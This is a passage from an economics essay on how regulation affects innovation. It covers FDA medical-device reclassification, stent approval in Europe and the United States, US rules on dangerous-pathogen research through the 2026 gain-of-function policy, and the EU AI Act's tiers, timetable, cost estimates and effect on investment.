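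| Class III to II | First-time companies submitting devices | 0.07 | 0.42 | 600% |
| Class II to I | Patent filings | 16.46 | 10.35 | 63% |
| Class II to I | New companies filing patents | 7.45 | 5.38 | 72% |

Some of the percentages are large because the starting numbers were tiny. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses a 2023 version of the study, Brookings Institution health policy researcher Matthew Fiedler listed baselines of about 8 patents and 0.5 new devices a year for the Class III types. The 600 percent increase in new companies means that a typical device type went from one newcomer every 14 years to one every two years. Across all 12 types, that is about five extra companies a year.

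With only 12 device types, the estimates are also imprecise. The estimated increase in patents is 141 percent, with a margin of error running from roughly 20 to 260 percent. But the other two comparison groups give even larger increases, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Fiedler, who doubts other parts of the study, accepts that moving a device out of Class III can greatly affect patents and entry.

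Submissions rose as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early submissions were probably finished products that companies had held back because approval cost too much, or devices already on sale in Europe. Patents are therefore the better sign of new research, but Rogers found them by searching for keywords, which also picked up related inventions such as drugs. When Rogers counted only patents that a language model identified as devices, the increase in patents was about two thirds as large.

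The least experienced firms raised their submissions by about 850 percent after devices moved to Class II, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced. Among publicly traded companies, the smallest increased their patenting most. This strongly supports the claim that fixed compliance costs keep small companies out of a field. Large firms had not just set up subsidiaries to take advantage of the change, at least in spinal implants, where only one of the 20 new manufacturers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary.

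The evidence for moves to Class I is weaker. The 63 percent rise in patents could be due to chance. The 72 percent rise in new companies is statistically significant in the main analysis, but the estimate is only about 26 percent in a model that estimates proportional changes directly, and that rise could also be due to chance.

Rogers reports that prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32 percent after the devices moved to Class I. The underlying estimate is a fall of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, or about 27 percent. It covers only 15 device types, many used in routine laboratory tests, and only two years of prices before the change. Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13 percent. Prices very likely fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

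Prices did not clearly change after devices moved from Class III to Class II, though older summaries of the research suggest otherwise. A Cato Institute brief (2023) reported a tenfold rise in new entrants and a 40 percent fall in prices after such moves, based on an earlier version of the research that used claims from one university hospital system.

### Injuries and the threat of lawsuits

To measure safety, Rogers counted reports of deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events in an FDA database. According to the study's summary, severe events did not increase after deregulation, but the detailed results for moves from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Before the change, each device type averaged 0.25 reported hospitalisations a year. Afterwards, it had about three more a year than the comparison devices. The estimate is similar with all three comparison groups, but it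 is statistically significant with only one of them under the main method and with all three under an alternative method.

Hospitalisations could have risen without the devices becoming more dangerous, because companies were selling many more products and more patients were probably using them. Rogers could match only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, and so could not calculate injuries per use. Total harm may have risen, but nobody knows whether the risk to each patient did.

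After devices moved from Class II to Class I, which removed a safety review, reported hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths may have fallen as well. Inventors also mentioned safety in their patents more often. Rogers attributes these changes to companies becoming easier to sue.

Until the mid-1990s, American courts often held that FDA clearance of a Class II device protected its maker from injury claims under state law. Class I devices, which had no clearance, lacked this protection. A company whose device moved to Class I therefore avoided the review but faced a greater risk of paying damages, which gave it a reason to prevent injuries. Critics of early rules, including Dickinson and Frazier, recommend replacing approval with liability in this way.

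The incentive should be weaker for a small company, which can go bankrupt instead of paying in full. The data fit this prediction. Among the largest firms, the chance of filing a safety-related patent more than doubled. Small firms responded less, and serious injuries from their devices fell less. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their products.

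In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. The number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years, a faster response than in the 1990s. Rogers found no significant change in injuries or recalls. Most manufacturers of these devices had no protection from lawsuits to lose, so this finding supports the liability explanation. It also suggests that the FDA's review had been doing little to prevent injuries from these particular devices.

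Fiedler raised a serious problem with the injury data from the 1990s. The database began including manufacturers' reports only in 1996, just as many devices moved to Class I. Reported injuries then rose for both the relaxed devices and the comparison group. The fall that Rogers measures is a smaller rise for the relaxed devices, which might have occurred because the new reporting affected the two groups differently. The groups had similar trends before 1996, but this is weak evidence that they were comparable, because the database contained so few injuries then. Fiedler suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had included throughout.

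In Rogers's 2025 version, reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, as did injuries per procedure for the 15 device types with suitable data. Recalls eventually fell by about half, but the decline began around seven years after the change. These checks make it less likely that a reporting error explains the whole result.

A 1996 Supreme Court ruling complicates the liability explanation. The ruling weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits, so companies whose devices moved to Class I in 1998 had already lost much of that protection. Some of the improvement in safety may be due to the court's decision. This would still be evidence that lawsuits can make products safer, but weaker evidence that ending the FDA's review did so.

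### When to relax a rule

Rogers also asked whether the effect on safety depended on how long a device had existed. When a device is new, its makers are still learning how it can fail, and testing before sale can reveal problems they would not have thought to look for. Once they understand the failures, every manufacturer can learn from a published standard how to avoid them.

Safety is measured here as the share of reported problems that were serious, which depends less on how many people use a device than a count of problems does. Among devices moved from Class III to Class II, this share tended to rise after the change if the device was less than about 30 years old and fall if it was older. Each additional year of age lowered the estimated effect by about half a percentage point, so relaxing the rules at 10 years instead of 30 would add about 10 percentage points to the serious share.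 For devices moved to Class I, the effect switched from a rise to a fall at about 63 years.

Patents also increased most for the youngest devices moved out of Class III. Relaxing the rules early therefore brings the most new research but is most likely to increase harm.

A regulator should not treat 30 or 63 years as a deadline. The first figure comes from only 25 device types, including some whose makers had asked for the change. The second depends on a relationship so weak that a small error could shift the figure by decades. Rogers also dated each device from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, which may be long before many patients used it. Spinal fusion implants, for example, are dated from a 1953 article on the operation. More than 80 percent of current Class III types are over 30 years old by this measure, but they include devices whose rules the FDA has had good reasons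 not to relax.

### Why these devices cannot settle the argument about first rules

Every device Rogers studied was already established and had been through the stricter process at least once. The strict rules had produced much of the evidence that later justified relaxing them, as with the contact lens applications. A country that started with light rules would not have had that evidence. The FDA also chose to relax the rules for devices that seemed relatively safe, and Fiedler warns that these devices had very different profiles from the rest of Class III.

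The study also cannot count devices that nobody developed because the first approval was too expensive, so early rules could do more harm than Rogers's figures suggest. It cannot count the dangerous devices that early rules kept off the market either, and including those would make the rules more beneficial. Rogers acknowledges that the estimates concern improvements to existing technologies and provide little evidence about radically new ones.

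### The penalty for being first

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) bears more directly on new technology because it compares the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device through the FDA with the companies that followed. Pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. The delay cost at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market, which would be about $6.6 million on the survey's average of $94 million.

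Earlier research on drugs had found that regulators favoured the first entrant. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern points out that drugs "are a relatively homogeneous category of products" and that regulators have had decades of practice with them. Two new devices may have little in common, so the first applicant has to work out with the agency what evidence to submit.

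In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) examines more than three decades of device approvals and finds that pioneers waited longer largely because of uncertainty about the content and format of the application. Technical novelty had little to do with the delay. Once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, later applicants won approval faster.

Some of that improvement may have come from the agency's growing experience, since it tends to write guidelines after it has seen a few applications. Even so, the finding supports defenders of early rules on one point, because companies that need approval anyway seem to benefit when the regulator tells them early what it wants. It also supports the critics, because the pioneer spends money teaching the regulator and the pioneer's competitors benefit. Stern found that companies short of money were less likely to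 be pioneers, so small companies may wait for someone else to go first, which is harmful in a field that depends on new ideas. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing draft guidelines before the first application arrives, or by paying part of the pioneer's costs.

### Stents in Europe and the United States

Europe and the United States have required different amounts of evidence for the same new devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to study coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Their data covered monthly prices and sales from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

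In Europe, a manufacturer needed a private organisation to certify that its device was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that the device was effective, which generally meant a large randomised trial.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
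| Median total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

About four fifths of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, and the rest arrived an average of 10 months later. European doctors had more stents to choose from but knew less about them.

Grennan and Town studied stents already on sale in Europe to find out whether the extra information was worth having. Only some of these stents were also undergoing trials for American approval. If doctors learned from the trials, they should have changed how they used the stents being tested as results came in.

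Over two years, use of stents being tested in American trials rose to about 2.7 times its initial level, relative to the number of patients who received no stent. Use of stents not in those trials rose to about 1.6 times its initial level. Differences in popularity among the stents in trials also stabilized, as one would expect if doctors were becoming surer of their quality. One stent, CoStar, had looked promising in small studies, but its European sales collapsed when a large American trial found it less effective than its rivals.

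In this simple comparison, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The evidence that doctors learned from trials is stronger because Grennan and Town found no such pattern for balloon catheters, which faced similar requirements on both continents. Their full model, which uses sales of each stent at each hospital, also suggests that doctors learned a good deal from trials and almost nothing from ordinary use. In ordinary use, nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

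The model accounts for the value of this information, the cost of trials and the harm of making patients wait. It implies that requiring trials at least 16 to 17 months longer in Europe would have raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers there by 3 to 7 percent. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. Europe also benefited from tests that were required in the United States but not in Europe. If the United States had tested as little as Europe, European welfare would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

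These results show that compliance work can produce useful knowledge as well as paperwork. Doctors used what the trials found, even in countries whose regulators had not asked for it. The results also suggest that tracking patients after approval could be a cheaper way to get this knowledge. If hospitals learned as much this way as from a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could allow devices onto the market earlier and raise welfare by 15 to 18 percent. Hospital records are unlikely to be that informative, because doctors do not choose stents at random, but they could reveal rare failures that a trial would miss.

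Grennan and Town do not consider whether stricter testing discourages companies from inventing stents, which is the critics' main concern. Both regions required basic safety tests, so the study compares more evidence with less and cannot show what would happen with none. The stents were also mostly improved versions of a device doctors already knew.

Europe has since tightened its rules, beginning with a new regulation in 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review, reports that until recently the evidence that the resulting delays reduce innovation came largely from companies' own accounts. One new study it describes uses a model in which approval delays use up part of a device's patent life. The model predicts that giving high-risk devices up to three more years of protection would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 percent. No one has yet measured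 the effect of Europe's stricter rules with a comparison as careful as Rogers's.

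## Research on dangerous pathogens after 2001

After 2001 Congress tightened the rules for American research on dangerous pathogens, the bacteria and viruses that could cause an epidemic or serve as weapons. It greatly increased the budget for this research at almost the same time, so nobody has a comparison for this field as clean as Rogers's.

### The laws of 2001 and 2002

Congress first acted to control dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man with no proper laboratory obtained plague bacteria from a supplier. The government drew up a list of "select agents", organisms and toxins that pose a severe threat to health, and required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving one. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, infecting 22 people and killing five. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that the FBI then asked for a list of every laboratory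 holding anthrax bacteria. That list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that already had the bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people from handling listed agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most visitors from countries that the United States accuses of sponsoring terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required every laboratory holding a listed agent to register, meet security standards, accept inspections and submit its staff for background checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

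Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the rules drafted in December 2002 affected more than 1,500 institutions and would cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the following year. Much of this cost was fixed, such as the price of a locked storeroom. The rules also treated very different organisms alike until the government, following a 2010 presidential order, placed 13 agents in a top tier with extra security.

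The laws' effect on safety is hard to judge. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft, but there are no comparable figures from before the laws. Investigators of the 2001 letters concluded that the spores had come from a federal laboratory, which suggests that keeping outsiders away addresses only part of the danger. Morse, who helped design the original rules, cites a survey in which 93 percent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

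Civilian federal spending on research and development against biological weapons rose from $135 million in fiscal 2001 to nearly $2.4 billion in the budget proposed for fiscal 2008. Some microbiologists thought this money came at their expense. Miller reports in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that 758 of them signed an open letter saying that NIH grants for other work on bacteria and yeast had fallen sharply since 2000. The NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases said the opposite. If the signatories were right, funding for this other work fell because of the government's new research priorities, not the cost of its rules.

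### Papers per million dollars

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the laws' effects. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after 2002, leaving out those that the rules would not affect, such as reviews. They then divided the number of papers by the millions of dollars awarded, using funding figures from two databases of federal research awards. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list.

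The researchers could not match individual papers to the grants that funded them, so each result is a ratio of two totals. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published averages.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise beyond that for *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
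| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

Accounts of the study disagree about the last row. In *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a *Scientific American* podcast, Graber said that the figures for *Klebsiella* stayed the same, which appears to be a mistake. The day after the paper came out, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported a fall from 26 to 17 in its news summary *NEWS SCAN* (2010), and Morse gives the same figures.

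The study's best-known conclusion, a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on listed agents, does not correct for the general trend. The cost per paper rose by a factor of 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7, for anthrax, and by 26 ÷ 17, or about 1.5, for *Klebsiella*, which faced no new security rules. Dividing the first factor by the second gives an adjusted increase of about 3.7. Because an average reported as 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, the adjusted increase could be anywhere between about 3.2 and 4.4.

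### How much of the increase was compliance?

In a survey of researchers working with listed agents in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent said they had used research money for required security improvements. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that researchers told Casman money was going on cameras, guards and walls, and that some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a few drops from one container to another. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said that getting access to a high-containment laboratory had taken about a month in 1998 and now took six to nine months. Congress was not responsible for all of that delay, because the Army had added its own requirements.

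The official cost estimate gives a rough idea of how much security spending could explain the figures for anthrax. A laboratory that once produced 17 papers for $1 million would have needed about $1.5 million for the same number after the general rise in costs, but the later average implies about $5.7 million. The highest official estimate, $730,400, covers less than a fifth of the difference. For a laboratory producing three papers, the difference is about $730,000, so that amount would explain all of it. Security could therefore account for most of the increase if anthrax research took place mainly in small groups, and much less if it took place in large ones. This calculation leaves out the cost of slower work, the researchers' main complaint.

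The surge in funding could also have lowered the ratio by itself, because papers appear years after the money that pays for them. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers a year, or 17 per million dollars. Its funding then rises to $50 million a year. Each dollar still produces as many papers, but they take three years to appear. For the first three years, the field still publishes 170 papers a year, or 3.4 per million. The average over the first six years is about 10 per million, which would look like a large loss of efficiency even though none had occurred.

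A comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot correct for this, because research on it was not subject to the new rules but also did not receive the new money. A better comparison would be an unlisted organism whose research funding grew as fast as anthrax's.

New buildings are another possible cause. Congress's audit office found that NIH's infectious disease institute had awarded money for 11 high-containment laboratories in fiscal 2003 and four more in 2005, and that none was operating by January 2007 (GAO 2007). Such laboratories were expensive and produced no papers during construction. But construction took only about a tenth of all federal money for research and development against biological weapons between 2001 and 2007. If the same share applied to anthrax and Ebola, excluding construction would raise papers per dollar by only about 11 percent.

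Morse thinks the kind of research may have changed too. Experiments on live animals, especially primates, are expensive in high containment, and the study did not adjust for them. Vaccine development may also produce fewer papers per dollar than basic biology, without being any less useful. Morse adds that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. This would have affected *Klebsiella* research as well, so the comparison should already allow for most of it.

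The laws probably made this research more expensive, but the adjusted figures are better treated as upper limits. The Ebola result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' strongest complaints, because if paperwork had typically doubled the time a project took, the cost per paper should have risen by more than 1.5-fold.

### More papers and more researchers

The total number of papers on both organisms rose after 2002, and so did the number of researchers and institutions. A few prominent scientists announced that they would stop studying listed agents, but many more people joined the field. Many of the newcomers soon left, a pattern that Dias and colleagues did not find in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of them were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

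Research on dangerous pathogens became less concentrated, and even military laboratories began to collaborate more. Critics had predicted that the work would concentrate in a few institutions that could afford the security, as the fixed-cost argument implies. But there was so much new money that institutions could pay for security and still have funds for research. In a field with a flat budget, the same rules might well have driven smaller groups out.

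The results for foreign collaboration are mixed, although Grant's article reports a decline for both organisms. Papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax, and the anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve holding live, dangerous bacteria. This would be odd if the security rules were the cause, since they burdened the laboratories that held such bacteria most. Rules on sending samples abroad caused trouble in individual cases. Hensley's laboratory spent nine months trying to obtain from Germany a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

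Studies of published papers also miss research that nobody began. Berger's (2018) case studies of American pathogen rules therefore separated the direct cost of compliance from indirect effects such as abandoned projects and lost training opportunities. An abandoned project does not reduce papers per dollar if its money goes to something else.

*Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, argues that listing an agent raises costs and discourages the research that might justify removing it from the list. It proposes deciding in advance which experiments and results would be enough to downgrade an agent. The law requires a review of the list every two years, and according to the National Academies, the government has removed agents as well as added them.

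### France and Germany

France had studied anthrax for longer than the United States, and it also added layers of rules from the early 2000s. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, recounts the history of anthrax research at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where Louis Pasteur's successors had produced anthrax vaccines for decades. A new anthrax laboratory opened there in 1986 and studied the bacterium's genes, its toxins and possible treatments. Goossens, who worked at the institute, calls the rules' effect on this research "striking". Goossens ends the history in 2015 and hopes the work will one day resume.

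This account suggests that heavy rules can do more damage when they come without a surge of money. But it is one scientist's openly personal view of one institute, and a laboratory can also close because its leader retires or its funders lose interest.

Germany would make a useful comparison because it passed no new biosecurity law after the 2001 attacks. It relied on its existing laboratory safety laws, the oldest of which dated from 1900 and required scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens to hold a licence. If anthrax research held up better in Germany than in France over the following decade, the case against the French rules would be much stronger.

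### The pause of 2014

The laws of 2001 and 2002 let a laboratory continue its work if it paid for the necessary security. A laboratory does not have that option when a government withdraws funding from a type of experiment.

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research. Its supporters say it helps scientists anticipate how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory.

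The government meant to use the pause to weigh the risks against the benefits. NIH hired a consultancy, which could estimate how much riskier one experiment was than another but not how likely an accident was. Some of the missing data could have been collected, but nobody had done so. Suspending the experiments did not produce those data, because studies of laboratory accidents would have needed their own funding.

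The pause lasted until December 2017, far longer than the seven months in 1974 and 1975 when biologists held back their own recombinant DNA experiments. The government replaced it with a system in which health officials reviewed risky proposals before deciding whether to fund them. A broader policy followed in 2024.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told NIH and other agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy. NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended research was on antibodies and was not directly related to making a pathogen more dangerous.

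The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy in July, and it was due to take effect in mid-November. It applies to all pathogens, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It bars federal funding for seven types of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It also bars funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. No one has yet made such microbes. Scientists must assess the risks of their own proposals before applying, and a new government board then reviews any that might fall under the ban. The 40 suspended projects remain on hold.

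Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a move from a list of pathogens to a test of what the research might lead to. A list is easy to apply but misses experiments that could make a harmless organism dangerous. A test of consequences can catch those experiments, but scientists may not know beforehand whether their work will pass. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

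The penalties make this uncertainty more expensive. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. A scientist who receives $500,000 a year in such grants would lose $2.5 million over five years. If the scientist sees a 10 percent chance that officials will later judge an experiment to be forbidden, the expected loss is $250,000, and the scientist would be wise to avoid the experiment unless it is worth more than that. The government could reduce the expected loss by giving binding answers in advance, if the review board works quickly enough.

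CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training. The policy exempts essential medical products, but a ban on the basic research behind them could still delay future ones. The policy's defenders can reply that an accident with an enhanced virus might kill people all over the world, and that no laboratory could compensate for that harm. This is a strong reason to require permission before the most dangerous experiments instead of relying on liability, but a much weaker reason to suspend work on tuberculosis antibodies.

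The ban does not cover privately funded research. A working group is to consider rules for it, some of which would need new legislation. The policy also leaves computer-based biology eligible for funding. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will monitor research that combines biology with artificial intelligence instead of prohibiting funds for it.

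NIH is also revising the rules for ordinary laboratories. In August 2026, it proposed replacing its fifty-year-old guidelines on recombinant DNA with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026). The change would address the old complaint that the guidelines singled out organisms because of how scientists had made them.

Economists who try to measure the effect of the 2025 order will face the reverse of the problem Dias and colleagues had. Federal money surged when Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but in 2025 the government was cutting research while it tightened them. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, although judges have reversed some of the cuts. A general fall in papers on infectious disease would therefore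 reveal little about the 40 suspended projects. Following the suspended tuberculosis groups alongside similar groups that kept their grants would be more informative.

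## The European Union's AI Act and investment in AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI once a company sells it or puts it to use. It does not restrict what research grants may pay for, as the American policy on dangerous pathogens does. The Act became law in August 2024, but its heaviest duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on investment. Economists have instead studied the EU's 2018 data protection law, which worried investors for similar reasons.

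### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

| Tier | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour | No sale or use |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants; AI that keeps a machine safe | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark the output |
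| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost none |

An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes education, employment and law enforcement. Companies assess most systems on that list themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. For most listed uses, the Act therefore works more like REACH, the EU's chemicals law, than like drug approval.

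Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products. The main ones, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), require providers to document their models, summarise the training data, respect EU copyright law and give other developers the information they need to use a model responsibly. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Nagrath counts twelve developers that had probably crossed that threshold, seven of them American and one European.

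### Research and test environments

The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing on commercial products before they go on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most of the compliance cost therefore falls on projects that have already succeeded technically, which deters less investment than an upfront cost would. The exemption is narrower in practice, because a company that plans to sell a high-risk system must document the sources of its training data during the research.

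Each member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can develop and test a system with advice from the regulator. A company that follows the agreed plan does not face fines under the Act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents sandboxes as part of an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because they let regulators act early and still learn from what the companies discover. Spain opened the first national sandbox for high-risk AI.

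The evidence that sandboxes attract money comes from British finance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that firms which completed tests in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox received 6.6 times as much follow-on investment as firms outside it. The regulator admitted promising firms, which probably explains much of that gap. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements made a fairer comparison between firms that had entered the sandbox and similar firms that entered later. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 percent. That is still a useful gain for a start-up, but a sandbox has room for only a small number of companies.

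### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
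| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | – | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
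| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight, and the regulator may disagree. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

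The delay spared companies from complying with requirements that nobody had finished explaining. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, but it took effect only on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that those counting on a postponement had saved. Investors may now expect further delays, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that duties already in force continue to apply.

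The amendments to the AI Act narrowed the definition of a safety component, let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management, and removed most machinery from the Act's direct application. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. That is largely true of the duties on high-risk systems, but not of these three changes.

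One transitional rule could discourage improvements. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the requirements apply in full. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when they know how to make it safer. NuScale faced a similar penalty for improving a reactor that regulators had already approved.

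### Where the cost estimates come from

The best-known estimates of what the Act would cost date from 2021, when it was still a proposal.

| Estimate | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| €29,277 per high-risk system | Study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank | The system costs €170,000, and the company does none of the required work already |
| €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | The Commission's impact assessment | An average high-risk system, also costing about €170,000 |
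| €193,000–330,000 to set up quality management, then €71,400 a year | The CEPS study | The company has no quality management system |
| €31 billion over five years | Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Compliance adds 17 percent to all AI spending |
| Up to €400,000 for a small company | Center for Data Innovation | The company sells one high-risk system and starts from nothing |

The Center for Data Innovation's figures depend on the CEPS study. Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives about 17 percent, which the think tank applied to all spending on AI. The CEPS researchers objected that the percentage was meant only for high-risk systems, and only for companies not already doing any of the work. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. Counting only those systems would alone reduce the €31 billion estimate to between about €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

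The €400,000 figure is close to the highest set-up cost for quality management plus one year's upkeep. It is more plausible than the €31 billion figure, but it applies to a company at the top of the range, which would pay the set-up cost only once, however many systems it sold. Fixed compliance costs like this one hurt small firms most.

None of these figures reflects the current law. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the estimates omit the duties that matter most to the largest developers. The final text also excludes some uses on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, and the 2026 amendments lightened the requirements for smaller companies. A new estimate would require counting the systems that are actually high-risk and asking companies what they would have spent on testing without the law.

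### Venture deals and withheld products

Large investments in European AI have continued since the Act became law. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment. The deal shows that European AI could still attract large investments under the new duties, but one deal is little evidence about the companies that never found an investor.

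Critics also point to products that American companies have withheld from Europe. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) note that Meta and Apple both announced such decisions in the summer of 2024. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data to train its models, though people often cite both cases against the AI Act.

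The consequences also differed. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models that developers elsewhere could download and modify, still excluded companies based in the EU. This exclusion affected research more directly than Apple's delay, because it kept European developers from building on the models.

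### The data protection law as a precedent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied its effect on venture investment using deals from July 2017 to September 2018. They compared the change in funding for technology companies in the EU with the change for similar American companies over the same weeks.

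Their first results, published in November 2018, showed that, relative to the United States, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The losses were concentrated among young companies. A later version of the study found larger effects on companies that relied on data or sold directly to consumers, as one would expect if the law was the cause.

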